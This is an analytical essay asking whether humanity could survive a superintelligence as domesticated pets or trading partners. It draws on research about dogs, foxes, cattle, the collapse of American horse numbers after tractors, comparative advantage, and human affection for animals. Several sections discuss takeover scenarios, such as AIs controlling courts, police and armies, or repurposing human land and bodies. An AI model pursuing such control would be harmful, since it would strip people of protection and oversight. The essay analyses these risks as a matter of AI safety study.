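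People seem to have valued dogs long before farming. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* presents DNA evidence that by 14,300 years ago, genetically similar dogs lived with hunter-gatherers from Britain to Anatolia, even though these groups differed in ancestry and culture. This suggests that the groups exchanged dogs and therefore probably valued them, though the DNA doesn't show why.

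Breeding dogs for a job works much like Belyaev's experiment. Lord and colleagues explain that breeders of working dogs start with animals that already show the right behaviour, such as herding sheep or not killing them, and breed from the best. Behaviour can change noticeably in as few as three generations. A dog's breed should therefore be a good guide to how it behaves.

Breed is a poor guide to an individual dog's behaviour. For *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes*, Morrill, Hekman and colleagues (2022) surveyed the owners of 18,385 purebred and mixed-breed dogs and sequenced the DNA of 2,155 dogs. Genes accounted for more than 25% of the variation in most behavioural traits, but breed explained just 9% of the behavioural differences between individual dogs.

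The two figures are compatible because dogs of the same breed also differ from one another genetically. One of the traits was biddability, or how readily a dog responds to human direction. Morrill and colleagues found that border collies stood out from other dogs on average, but individual collies varied widely, and collie ancestry had only a small effect in mixed-breed dogs. Breeds leaned weakly towards the work their ancestors had done. TheScienceBreaker's *How mixed-breed dogs resolve the “horoscopes” surrounding dog breeds* also reports strong evidence that genes contribute to retrieving, pointing and howling.

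The survey is limited because owners described their own dogs, and their answers about life at home are weak evidence of how a dog would manage a flock. Selection for usefulness could also have succeeded despite the 9% figure. Morrill and colleagues propose that the behaviours people associate with particular breeds developed over thousands of years, before the breeds existed, and that modern breeds differ mainly in looks. On this view, selection for usefulness shaped dogs in general, and breeders later sorted them by appearance for the show ring.

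Dogs varied in looks before there were breed clubs. People often used to credit the extremes of size and shape to breeders of the past few centuries, especially the Victorians. *The emergence and diversification of dog morphology* (Evin, 2025) uses three-dimensional measurements to compare 643 skulls of dogs and their wild relatives from the past 50,000 years. The sample included 158 modern dogs and 86 modern wolves, according to Dunham's report for Reuters. A recognisable dog skull first appears about 11,000 years ago, and dogs of that period already varied a good deal.

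Skulls can't show whether people bred early dogs for different jobs, although CNRS, the French national research agency, suggests that archaeologists may need to reassess how many roles prehistoric dogs had. In a University of Exeter release, Greger Larson, the senior author, attributes the variety to "natural ecological pressures" as well as to life with humans. Dogs in the far north and dogs in farming villages ate different food in different climates, and might have diverged without anybody planning it.

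The oldest dog confirmed by DNA lived some 15,800 years ago, so people had dogs for almost 5,000 years before a distinctive dog skull appears in the measurements. They therefore didn't keep those early dogs for a cute face with a short muzzle.

### Appeal

Dogs could still have won people over with their facial expressions, which leave no trace in bone. Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, examined the muscle that raises the inner end of the eyebrow. This movement makes a dog's eyes look bigger and more like a baby's, and it resembles an expression humans make when sad. They dissected the heads of six dogs and four wolves. Five of the dogs had the muscle, while the wolves had only a few fibres or a small tendon in its place. The other facial muscles were much the same in both species, except for one near the eye.

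The team also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves for about two minutes each while a stranger stood in front of them. The median dog raised its inner brows ten times and the median wolf twice, and only dogs made the most intense brow raises. Kaminski and colleagues conclude that people, perhaps without noticing, took better care of dogs with expressive eyebrows, and that those dogs left more descendants.

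Ten heads is a small sample, and the one dog without the muscle was a Siberian husky, a breed more closely related to wolves than many other breeds are. Twenty of the 27 filmed dogs were Staffordshire bull terriers, so the behavioural comparison is largely between wolves and one type of dog.

Coyotes pose a more serious problem. In *Coyotes can do ‘puppy dog eyes’ too*, Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024) dissected ten coyotes and found a well-developed eyebrow muscle. They tested the DNA of four and found no significant dog ancestry that could explain it. African wild dogs have the muscle as well. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestor of all these animals had it and grey wolves lost it, in which case dogs only kept it.

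Dogs may not raise their inner brows as a signal to people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which dogs raised them more often when a machine fed them than when an attentive person did. The brow movement occurred without an eye movement only 6% of the time. An earlier experiment found that dogs raised their brows more when people were paying attention, so the question is unresolved.

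Even if the muscle is ancient, people might favour the dogs that use it most. Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013), in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, tested this in four British animal shelters, using speed of adoption as a proxy for selection. They filmed 29 bull-breed dogs for two minutes each, counted their facial movements and recorded how long each waited for a home. After excluding two dogs with unusually long stays, they found that dogs that raised their brows more were adopted sooner. Their fitted curve predicts a wait of about 50 days for a dog that raises its brows five times in two minutes, 35 days for ten times and 28 days for fifteen.

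Tail-wagging, which most people take as a sign of friendliness, was associated with a longer wait for adoption. Waller and colleagues suspect that adopters respond more to a babyish face than to real signs of temperament.

The researchers acknowledge that the result is fragile. They compared a dozen measures with the dogs' length of stay, and one or two of that many comparisons can look significant by chance. None remained significant after a standard correction for this. The study was also correlational, so something else about the expressive dogs may have attracted people. Adoption also counts as selection only if the adopted dog later has puppies, which a neutered dog can't do.

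Later research on shelters gives mixed support at best. *Behaviors of Shelter Dogs During Harnessing and Leash Walks* describes behaviour as a weaker predictor of length of stay than traits such as age and size. In one earlier study it cites, only three of 41 kennel behaviours predicted how long a dog stayed. *The Effect of Baby Schema in Cats on Length of Stay* found that facial expression made no difference to the adoption of shelter cats.

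People plausibly prefer some faces to others, but it is much less certain that this preference shaped how dogs evolved. An appealing face is also not enough to make an animal a pet, since coyotes have dog-like eyebrows and hardly anyone keeps one.

### What the keeper wants

All of these traits are defined by what people want or will tolerate. Trut's team scored foxes on how they reacted when a person reached for them. A shepherd judges a dog by how it handles his sheep, and Waller's team counted the days until someone took each dog home. Raccoons have no keepers, but they too have to be calm around humans in particular, because the bins they feed from are near humans.

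Animals of the same kind diverge when their owners want different things from them. Wiener, Sánchez-Molano and colleagues (2017) found in *Genomic data illuminates demography, genetic structure and selection* that British Labradors used as working dogs, pets and show dogs differ genetically. *Genomic Characterization of External Morphology Traits in Kelpies*, by Chew, Willet and colleagues (2019), describes how the kelpie, an Australian herding dog, has split into working and show types that are easy to tell apart. Selection does not always favor tameness. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* compares the tame Russian foxes with an aggressive strain, and breeders of Spanish fighting bulls want an animal that charges.

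The claim that domestication selects for tameness therefore reflects what human keepers want, and it may not hold for a keeper that wants something else. A superintelligence that kept humans to study their natural behaviour would have a reason to avoid breeding calm ones. One that wanted work from humans would select for whatever the work required, if there was any work that machines couldn't do better. Sad-looking eyes affect people because people are already inclined to look after babies, and they may not affect a machine without that inclination.

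Tameness is the most plausible exception, because almost any keeper might prefer captives that cause less trouble. The Canadian fox farmers wanted fur, yet experts of the time noticed that docile foxes bred better, and Lord and colleagues explain that chronic stress limits breeding in captivity. A superintelligence that wanted a lasting human population could face the same problem and favour people who coped well with being kept. This would affect which humans it kept, but wouldn't give it a reason to keep any. A keeper that nobody could hurt would also have less need for tame captives than a fox farmer has.

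We can't use foxes or dogs to test whether humans would make good pets for a superintelligence until someone specifies what the superintelligence would want from a pet.

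## Which animals survived, and what happened when they stopped being useful

The hopeful argument also holds that the animals humans took control of have survived and often live well. Dogs have clearly survived in large numbers. In *One billion dogs?*, Gompper extrapolates from hundreds of local estimates to much larger regions and arrives at 986,913,500 dogs. He calls the figure "undoubtedly inexact" and allows that the true number may be 10% below a billion or 20% above it. The IUCN Canid Specialist Group, which assesses the dog's wild relatives for the international list of threatened species, estimates that there are 200,000 to 250,000 grey wolves. That is roughly 4,000 to 5,000 dogs for every wolf.

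It is much harder to say how many of the dogs are pets. WellBeing News reports that about 60% share human homes, which would be 480 to 600 million. *The relative benefits for environmental sustainability of vegan diets* cites an estimate of 471 million kept dogs in 2018. It also cites an estimate of about 700 million dogs in total, with around 75% roaming freely, which would leave 175 million that don't. These figures differ partly because a dog can have an owner and still roam. Counting is difficult even in rich countries. One survey puts the number of cats in the United States at 61.1 million, and another implies 120.1 million.

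Wolves are far less numerous than dogs, but they have survived without being kept by people and aren't close to dying out. The species has lost about 30% of its original range, according to *Long-term dynamics and distribution of large carnivores in Poland*. Since the 1970s, legal protection and people moving from the countryside to cities have helped wolves return to parts of the United States and much of Europe.

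The comparison for cats is rougher, because domestic cats descend from the African wildcat and the available figures are for a related species, the European wildcat. By one estimate, people kept about 373 million cats in 2018. For European wildcats, KORA, a Swiss foundation that studies carnivores, has found only scattered and broad estimates, including one of about 1,100 in Switzerland. NatureScot's *Wildcat (Felis silvestris)* lists the species as of "Least Concern" in Europe and globally. In Scotland, however, only 30 to 430 remain, according to NatureScot's *Conservation of the wildcat (Felis silvestris) in Scotland*. Domestic cats are part of the reason, because they interbreed with the wildcats, infect them and compete with them for prey.

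The contrast between domesticated animals and their wild ancestors is most extreme in cattle. Their ancestor, the aurochs, went extinct in 1627, when the last known animal died in Poland. Today the world's cattle weigh 420 million tonnes, compared with 390 million for humans and 21 million for dogs, according to Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals*.

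Whether cattle have done well depends on whether we judge by the lineage or by the individual animals. Cattle continue the lineage of the aurochs, and their population is so enormous that a geneticist might call them one of the most successful large mammals ever. But farmers usually slaughter beef cattle before they turn three, though cattle can live for about twenty years. Someone who hopes that people will be all right under a superintelligence is presumably thinking of individual people, and the success of the cattle lineage is no reason to expect that individuals would be all right.

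### The species that nobody kept

Dogs, cats and cattle come to mind because people kept them. *A survey of the transmission of infectious diseases/infections* gives the number of mammal species on the complete 2005 list as 5,416. Lists of domesticated mammals vary with the definition, but even a generous one that includes reindeer, ferrets and guinea pigs has only a few dozen names. Fifty would be less than 1% of all mammals. Pets and farm animals are therefore a tiny and biased sample for judging how animals fare under humans, because they are the ones that suited people.

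A species could fail to be domesticated for reasons that had little to do with how useful it might be. Dutch and German settlers in Africa apparently tried and failed to domesticate zebras. Jared Diamond listed six obstacles, any one of which could rule out a species: a diet that is hard to supply, slow growth, failure to breed in captivity, a vicious temper, a tendency to panic and an unsuitable social structure. Humans present some of these obstacles but not others. They eat almost anything and live in groups, but they take nearly twenty years to grow up and have a long history of killing their captors.

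*Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?* tested some of the proposed traits on hoofed mammals. Body size, living in groups and breadth of diet made no significant difference. Only susceptibility to capture myopathy did. This severe stress reaction breaks down the muscles of a chased or captured animal, including its heart. Zebras are prone to it and horses aren't. The paper tentatively suggests that horses lost the reaction because many of the large predators that hunted their ancestors died out, while zebras still needed it. If that is right, horses were domesticated partly through luck.

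Most mammal species have never been domestic and still exist, though in smaller numbers, so the 1% figure shouldn't be used against the hopeful argument as if it were the share of mammals that survived humans. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domestic mammals together. Since then, the wild total has fallen by more than half, while humans and domestic mammals have grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. Our World in Data puts the decline in wild mammals over the past 100,000 years at roughly 85%. Marine mammals have lost about 70% of their mass since the 1850s, but only about 2% of their species are recorded as extinct.

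A weaker species can therefore survive alongside a stronger one without becoming its pet, as long as it has somewhere to live. But wild mammals still have habitat partly because people haven't found a profitable use for some mountains, deserts and stretches of ocean. A superintelligence with better technology might find uses for those places.

### The American horse

American farms provide an unusually good record of what happened to a useful animal once something else could do its work. The US farm census counted 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 25.2 million in 1920, so steam engines and railways hadn't stopped their numbers from growing. USDA's *Horses and Mules* gives the counts for later years.

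| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24,066,912 | |
| 1920 | 25,224,298 | +5% |
| 1930 | 18,906,180 | −25% |
| 1940 | 13,946,562 | −26% |
| 1950 | 7,613,599 | −45% |
| 1959 | 2,955,256 | −61% |

The totals include donkeys and leave out horses that worked in towns. They fell by 88% from 1920 to 1959. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007), which gives figures for every fifth year, puts the peak at 26.5 million in 1915 and also shows a fall of 88% by 1960.

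Tractors were faster and cheaper than horses and mules. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, cites a 1943 study in the South in which using a tractor instead of mules cut the operating cost per acre by up to 50% for some jobs. In 1940 there was one tractor for every four farms, and the average farm had two work animals. By 1956 the average farm had about one tractor and less than one horse or mule.

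Horses and mules lost their usefulness gradually. They stayed in use longest on small cotton and tobacco farms in the South, where labour was cheap and many farmers couldn't afford a tractor with all its implements. A survey found that about 85% of farm horses and mules in 1956 belonged to farms that worked them at least one day that year. But about two-thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days, and the animals had to be fed all year.

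Many of the horses and mules that farmers no longer wanted went to slaughter. In 1940, federally inspected plants killed about 19,000 for animal food, equal to 6% of that year's decline in the number on farms. In 1956 they killed 185,000, equal to about 49% of that year's decline. Most of the meat went into food for pet dogs and cats.

Horse numbers later recovered somewhat because people took up riding for pleasure, but nobody knows exactly by how much. In the early 2000s the Department of Agriculture counted 3.75 million horses and related animals, a survey by the American Veterinary Medical Association found 5.1 million, and the American Horse Council, which lobbies for the horse industry, found 9.2 million. Kilby trusts the largest figure most, arguing that the first two surveys mostly reached different owners and that their totals, adjusted to 2003, add up to about 9.1 million. The American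 Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact of the Horse Industry in the USA* gives 6.65 million, about a quarter of the 1915 peak.

Public affection also protects some horses that have no owner, but only within a budget. People rounded up free-roaming horses in the American West for pet food until a 1971 federal law protected those on public land. Officials remove animals when a herd outgrows its range. By 2006, about 26,000 were living in government holding facilities, and Kilby reports that their upkeep took $20.1 million of the programme's $39.6 million budget for 2005. To avoid paying for lifetime care, Congress had by then allowed officials to sell horses that nobody would adopt, without restricting what buyers did with them.

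### From horses to humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that horse numbers fell by "upwards of 80 percent" from the peak, and that the same fall in the human population would be the worst event in history. With about 8 billion people alive today, an 80% fall would leave 1.6 billion, roughly the world's population in 1900. The full 88% would leave slightly less than 1 billion. Anyone who cites horses as evidence that humans would survive should accept that the same evidence allows for a loss of seven billion people.

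Much of the decline could have come from farmers breeding fewer foals, though, rather than killing horses early. Horses live for 25 or 30 years, so almost every horse alive in 1915 would have died by 1960 anyway. Humans live longer. If nobody had another child for 45 years, roughly half of the people alive today would still be alive at the end, so an 88% fall in that time would mean billions of early deaths. Low birth rates alone could produce the same fall over a century or more. If each generation were half the size of the one before, it would take just over three generations.

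Yudkowsky and Soares think the remaining horses survived mainly because people loved them. They say a few horses stayed useful, and others had owners who loved horses and cared about their own in particular. This explanation fits the later recovery in horse numbers better than the low point, when most horses and mules on farms still did a little work.

They also argue that horse numbers would have fallen further if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more loving than real ones. Nobody can test this, but it shows how being liked could fail to protect an animal. People like horses largely for riding and company, and a machine could in principle provide both, just as the tractor took over ploughing. An owner would then have a reason to keep a real horse only if they cared about the horse itself.

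Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humans would survive a superintelligence only if they stayed useful to it or it cared about them. They rule out usefulness because a superintelligence could rearrange the matter and energy in human bodies into something that served it better. If so, Butler's hope that machines would keep needing people would also fail. But their argument assumes a machine with very advanced technology, and it may be a long time before any machine has that.

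### Would ants be worth paying?

Katja Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, doubts that humans would become useless so easily. She disputes the common argument that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. That argument assumes that ants have nothing to offer, and that people could simply take it if they did. Grace argues that ants could clean the insides of pipes, carry glue into cracks or chase other insects off crops. They could also leave a house on request, which would save the owner the trouble of killing them. People can't get most of these services by force, since the ants have to be alive to provide them.

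Grace estimates what the work would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt the ants away from foraging. Based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she thinks the colony could move about 70 grams a day, enough to clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria's floor. By comparison, a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

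She argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. People can't tell ants what they want done or offer them anything in return, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. An AI can talk to people. Even if people couldn't understand most of its ideas, it could still tell them to go somewhere else and offer to leave them alone if they did.

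This is a good objection to the ant comparison, but it doesn't show that humans would stay useful, and Grace doesn't claim it does. She points out that ants can do many things humans can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything humans can. Humans could then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to humans. But she thinks AI might become very powerful well before that point, in which case people could keep some niche jobs for a while, as mules did on small tobacco farms.

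Humans could always offer to get out of an AI's way, but this would only save the AI the trouble of removing them by force, so the offer would be worth less as the AI grew stronger.

### Comparative advantage

A more general economic argument doesn't depend on humans being better than machines at anything. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as they differ in how much of one good they give up to make more of another.

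Suppose that in one day a machine can either design 1,000 engine parts or clean 100 houses, while a person can either design one part or clean one house. The machine gives up ten designs for every house it cleans, and the person gives up only one. If the machine gives the person five designs to clean a house, the machine gains five designs, and the person gets five instead of one. The machine gains from this trade even though it cleans a hundred times faster than the person. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in cleaning.

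Ricardo's result compares trading with not trading, so it doesn't show whether a person's pay would cover the cost of keeping that person alive. In the example, the machine would never pay more than ten designs for a clean house, because it could clean the house itself in the time it takes to make ten designs. Suppose the land and energy that support one person for a day could run the machine for a fiftieth of a day. The machine would then produce 20 designs, twice the most that the person's work that day could be worth.

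People can live off their work only if someone will pay at least as much for a day of it as it costs to support a person for a day. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee this. As machines get cheaper, the most anyone will pay for human work tends to fall, because nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. The cost of supporting a person could also rise if machines need the same land and energy as people do.

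Mules faced the same problem. In 1956 a mule may still have had a comparative advantage over a tractor in planting a small field, but a few days of planting didn't pay for a year of feed.

Ricardo's result also assumes that the two trading parties are fixed. In his example, England trades cloth for Portuguese wine and has no way to convert Portugal into more of itself, whereas a superintelligence might be able to turn farmland into more machines.

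Trade alone wouldn't starve people who could still farm for themselves, since they could go back to living as they did before. The danger is that machines would outbid them for the land, or take it. Horses couldn't prevent this because they didn't own their pastures.

### Bargaining and the law

Dogs guard, herd and keep people company, and their owners give them food and shelter. Both sides often gain from this arrangement, which people sometimes describe as a trade, but the owner alone decides what the dog gets. The dog can't turn down an offer or ask for a better one. The same could happen to humans who remained useful to a superintelligence. Their usefulness would give it a reason to keep them alive, but no reason to give them more than they needed to go on working.

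Unlike dogs, humans can sign contracts, go to court and own property. Weaker parties that can do these things often live safely beside stronger ones. Large countries usually trade with small neighbours instead of invading them, and companies hire poor workers instead of enslaving them. Some optimists conclude that humans treat animals badly largely because animals can't take part in the institutions that make peaceful exchange attractive. They think AIs and humans could share such institutions.

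Property would also help people support themselves, because those who own land or shares can live on rent or dividends even if nobody will pay for their work. If machines made the economy a thousand times larger, a small part of it could support a person in comfort.

Language alone has never been enough to protect people. American slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, and could have paid them wages. Nor is language always necessary, since people look after newborn babies, who can't negotiate with anyone. The optimists can reply that language only makes fair exchange possible, and that suitable laws and customs are needed to make it likely.

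But laws restrain powerful people largely because other people acting together are more powerful and can enforce them. A small country can look for allies, and a worker can sue an employer in a court whose rulings the police enforce. If AIs controlled the courts, the police and the army, human property would be safe only as long as the AIs chose to protect it.

If many AIs traded with one another, they might have a reason to respect human property. They would probably want secure property themselves, and they might worry that robbing humans would set a dangerous precedent. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because a legal system can be reliable for its members and still exclude others. Slave societies protected the property of slaveholders for centuries while treating other human beings as part of that property.

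Humans would have the most bargaining power while AIs still needed them, but any agreement they made then would have to outlast that need, as a pension continues after the work has stopped. A retired worker can sue a pension fund that stops paying, and humans would need some comparable way to hold a superintelligence to its promise.

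## How much domestication depended on human affection

A pet dog that has never worked has nothing to bargain with and cannot appeal to a court. Its owners feed it because they are fond of it. Anyone who hopes that humans could live as pets is therefore counting on a superintelligence to feel a similar fondness or have some other reason to look after them. Affection has helped dogs and cats a great deal, but many animals became domesticated without it.

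### Babies, puppies and beetles

In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz suggested that people respond like parents to the baby schema, a set of infant features that includes big eyes, a large forehead and chubby cheeks. The young of most birds and mammals have these features too, so a puppy's face, or perhaps an adult dog's raised eyebrows, can set off a response that evolved for human babies.

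The response to cuteness seems to involve more than finding something sweet. Scientific American's *Why Do We Have Pets?* describes an experiment in which students who saw pictures of baby animals became quicker and more dexterous at a fiddly task with tweezers, and faster at a visual search task. The proposed explanation is that people are primed to pay attention when a fragile infant might be nearby. But being more careful with tweezers doesn't show that someone would feed an animal for fifteen years. The evidence that a babyish face helps shelter animals get adopted is also thin.

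The psychologist John Archer used Lorenz's idea to solve an evolutionary puzzle. The money, time and food that people spend on a pet could have gone to their own children or relatives, so natural selection should have discouraged pet-keeping. In *Reigning cats and dogs*, Archer (1997) points out that showing an evolutionary benefit would require evidence that pet owners have more children than other people. He knew of evidence only for minor benefits to health and well-being, but dogs and cats have clearly multiplied. He concludes that pets are social parasites because they benefit at their hosts' expense, although he stresses that the animals don't intend this.

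Archer compares pets to a small beetle, *Atemeles*, that lives in ant colonies. A limited number of signals, mostly touches and smells, govern how ants treat one another. The beetle mimics these signals, so the ants take it in and look after it. Archer says pets have similarly "broken the code" of human parenting, though less completely.

Archer thinks a cute face only starts the relationship. Dogs and cats also had to be fairly safe to live with and able to fit into human routines. They have moods that people can read, and they show obvious affection. Owners make up for the lack of conversation by behaving as if the animal understood them. In a longer paper, *Why do people love their pets?* (1997), he adds that some people get more satisfaction from a pet than from other humans, because the pet's devotion seems unconditional. Some owners in one American survey of vets had said they would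 rather lose their spouse than their pet.

Brain scans give some support to Archer's account. *Pet Face* (Borgi and Cirulli, 2016) describes a study that scanned women while they looked at photographs of their own child and their own dog. Both kinds of photograph activated regions involved in emotion, reward and affiliation. Only the child's activated certain other reward regions that matter in bonds between humans, while the dog's produced a stronger response in regions that process faces. The overlap fits the idea that dogs trigger part of the parental response, but it doesn't prove that the two feelings are the same, because one brain region can do many jobs.

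"Parasite" is probably too harsh a word for most dogs in history. A good sheepdog's work is worth more than its food, and even with modern pets it is unclear whether owners benefit overall, since some studies link owning a dog to a longer life and others find no link. But Archer's main claim, that pets benefit from a response humans already had for another reason, doesn't depend on every dog being a parasite.

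### The oxytocin study

In 2015 Miho Nagasawa and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had found a hormonal mechanism for the bond between dogs and their owners. Oxytocin is a hormone involved in birth, nursing and the bond between mothers and infants. The team measured it in the urine of about 30 dogs, 11 hand-reared wolves and the animals' owners, before and after each pair spent half an hour together. It rose in the eight or so dogs that gazed longest at their owners, and in those owners, but not in the other dogs, the wolves or their owners.

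In a second experiment, Nagasawa's team sprayed oxytocin into dogs' noses. The dogs gazed at their owners more, and the owners' oxytocin rose. The team proposed a loop in which a dog's gaze raises its owner's oxytocin, the owner responds with more affection, and this raises the dog's oxytocin. They suggested that the loop evolved during domestication, which would mean that dogs came to bond with humans through the same mechanism that bonds mothers to babies.

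Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) questioned the comparison with wolves in *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*. They re-analysed the data and found that 82% of the dog owners were women, compared with 55% of the wolf owners. Oxytocin had risen in women who owned either animal and stayed flat or fallen slightly in men, so the difference might have had little to do with the species. When they tested directly whether gazing affected oxytocin differently in dogs and wolves, they found no significant difference. The group of 11 wolves was also so small that, even if wolves had been exactly like dogs, it would have failed to show the link between gaze and oxytocin about 71% of the time.

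Fiset and Plourde (2015), in *Oxytocin-Gaze Positive Loop and the Coevolution of Human-Dog Bonds*, asked why only some dogs showed the oxytocin-gaze loop if the whole species had evolved it. All the dogs were adults, so they might have learned to gaze at people because it got them affection. Fiset and Plourde were also astonished that at least one of the researchers had taken part in the study with his own two dogs.

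Later experiments have mostly failed to find the effect in owners. In *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship* (2019), Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues had 20 women cuddle their own dog for 15 minutes, and on other days cuddle a dog they knew less well, stroke their own dog with an artificial hand, or stroke a furry toy dog. Oxytocin didn't rise significantly in the women or the dogs. It went up in 13 of the 20 women after they cuddled their own dog, but also in 12 of 19 after they stroked the toy. Stored urine samples gave inconsistent readings, which the team says could have hidden a small effect. But they also reviewed earlier studies and found the results so mixed that oxytocin's role "might be currently overrated", especially if researchers tend to publish only positive findings.

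In *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs’ increased oxytocin release*, Wirobski, Range and colleagues (2021) controlled for upbringing by testing ten wolves and 11 dogs that people had raised by hand in the same way and then kept in packs. Petting had no effect on oxytocin in either species, but oxytocin rose in both after they were given food. In ten pet dogs, however, oxytocin was higher the longer they spent in contact with their owner. Living as a pet therefore seems to matter more than descending from domestic animals. The women who petted the wolves and the pack dogs had no change in their own oxytocin.

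Confidence in oxytocin research has fallen more generally. A famous experiment had reported that an oxytocin nasal spray makes people more trusting, but *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* notes that six attempts to replicate the result had failed by 2015. In a large 2020 study, researchers including the original senior author gave up the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust.

People clearly love their dogs, as their grief for them shows, but these findings weaken the idea that dogs evolved a special hormonal influence over humans. The wolves in Wirobski's study all came to the fence to be petted by the people who had raised them and stayed in contact for 73% of the session. Trainers at the same centre also report closer relationships with the animals they raised. People and animals can evidently become attached to each other without thousands of years of shared evolution.

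### Twins and their dogs

If life with dogs had shaped human evolution, genes might affect who wants a dog. Fall, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of large genetic influences on dog ownership*, matched 85,542 Swedish twins to the national dog registers for 2001 to 2016. About 10% had registered a dog. When a woman owned a dog, her twin sister also owned one 40% of the time if they were identical and 25% if they were fraternal. The figures for men were 29% and 18%.

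Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twin grow up in equally similar surroundings, heritability is roughly twice the difference between their correlations. For women the correlations were 0.58 for identical twins and 0.35 for fraternal twins, which gives 2 × (0.58 − 0.35), or 46%. Fall and colleagues' full model gives 50% for women and 48% for men. Shared upbringing seemed to add little to the model, so they preferred a simpler one without it, which gives 57% for women and 51% for men.

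Gong, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *The genetic architecture of dog ownership*, searched the DNA of 97,552 people and found no variant reliably associated with owning a dog. Common variants together explained about 12% of the variation in dog ownership among the Swedish twins. When the team added people from other studies in Sweden, Norway and Britain, the figure dropped to about 2%, with a margin of error that included zero. Some of the gap may come from differing definitions of ownership, since a register records who is responsible for a dog, while some of the other studies only asked whether there was a dog at home. Rare variants may account for more of it. The twin estimate may also be too high, for instance because identical twins lead more similar lives than fraternal twins do.

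Heritability measures how far genes explain the differences between people in one population, in this case Swedes. So even if the twin estimate is right, it doesn't mean that love of dogs is 57% genetic. As Fall and colleagues point out, a trait that evolution had strongly favoured in everyone would vary very little and so have low heritability. The twin study is better evidence that people differ in how much they want a dog than that humans evolved to want one.

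### One biology, many customs

Societies also differ widely in how they treat pets. *Human-Pet Dynamics in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Gray and Young, 2011) examined ethnographic records of 60 societies and found that dogs were the most common pets. Gray and Young caution that the modern habit of treating pets as substitute children may be far from typical.

People's treatment of dogs depends partly on what the dogs do. *Function predicts how people treat their dogs in a global sample* (Chira, Kirby and colleagues, 2023) compared 124 societies and found closer relationships where dogs had more jobs. Affection and usefulness are hard to separate because people tend to grow fond of animals they work with.

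Wealth doesn't explain the variation very well. Greger Larson, who studies ancient DNA, told Smithsonian Magazine (*When Did People Start Keeping Pets?*) that people who have pets have free time and wealth. That may be true of people with pedigree cats, but recent hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers, from Amazonia to the Arctic, have also kept pets. Bradshaw (2017), in *The Way We Treat Our Pets Is More Paleolithic Than Medieval*, uses these groups as evidence of what pet-keeping was like before 10,000 BCE, when any pets must have included animals tamed from the wild.

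The psychologist Harold Herzog thinks biology can't account for such differences at all. In *Biology, culture, and the origins of pet-keeping*, Herzog (2014) accepts that people have inborn traits that make attachment to animals possible, such as parental urges and a liking for infantile features. But he argues that people mostly learn to keep pets by copying one another. His evidence is that dog breeds in the United States go in and out of fashion. Human genes can't change in a decade, so they can't explain these shifts.

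Herzog's argument explains which pets people choose better than it explains why they want pets at all. After all, fashions in food don't show that hunger is cultural. Still, if all humans share a caring response to babies but only some extend it to dogs, then the response alone isn't enough to make people care for an animal. It also has to extend to that animal, which seems to depend a lot on custom. Similarly, a superintelligence that cared about something might benefit humans only if its care extended to them.

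### Domestication without affection

Most domestication did not depend on human affection. The hunters who turned wild sheep into flocks wanted meat, and they could control which animals lived to breed without being fond of them.

Animals that lived off human leftovers needed even less from people. Villagers only had to tolerate wildcats, and the calmer cats would have eaten better whether or not anybody liked them. If domestication includes ants farming fungi, the keeper doesn't need any feelings we would recognise.

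Dogs are the most likely exception. If Francis Galton was right that they descend from wolf pups that hunter-gatherers adopted, affection may have been there from the beginning. Some researchers still prefer this account because recent hunter-gatherers seem unlikely to have left enough waste to support scavenging wolves. A pup needs months of feeding before it is useful, and it is hard to see why anyone would feed one that long unless they enjoyed having it around.

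Affection alone couldn't have domesticated wolves. People in small-scale societies have affectionately raised many young wild animals, but very few of those species became domestic. An adopted monkey or parrot usually leaves no descendants in the village, so people have to take the next generation of pets from the forest. Domestication requires animals to breed near people for many generations, and people who keep animals for meat may be better at arranging this than people who keep them for companionship.

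### What affection does explain

Affection explains only why people treat some animals well and keep them after the animals' work is gone.

Hens and dogs are both fully domestic, so domestication can't explain why one lives in a battery cage while the other sleeps on a sofa. Even within a species, one family may pay a vet to treat its rabbit while another fattens a very similar rabbit for dinner. Usefulness gives a keeper reason to improve an animal's care only while the improvement pays for itself. A farmer who treats a sick hen purely for her eggs will stop when the treatment costs more than the eggs are worth. Owners who love their dog often go well past that point, and this is the greatest benefit of affection for the animal. Archer, who argues that pets are parasites, observes that once people are emotionally involved, they go on caring for an animal that is a drain on them.

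The same difference matters when an animal's work disappears. After tractors replaced horses on American farms, fondness for horses and riding became a large part of why people still kept them. A cat in a flat without mice is already kept for reasons other than work, so it does not face the same risk.

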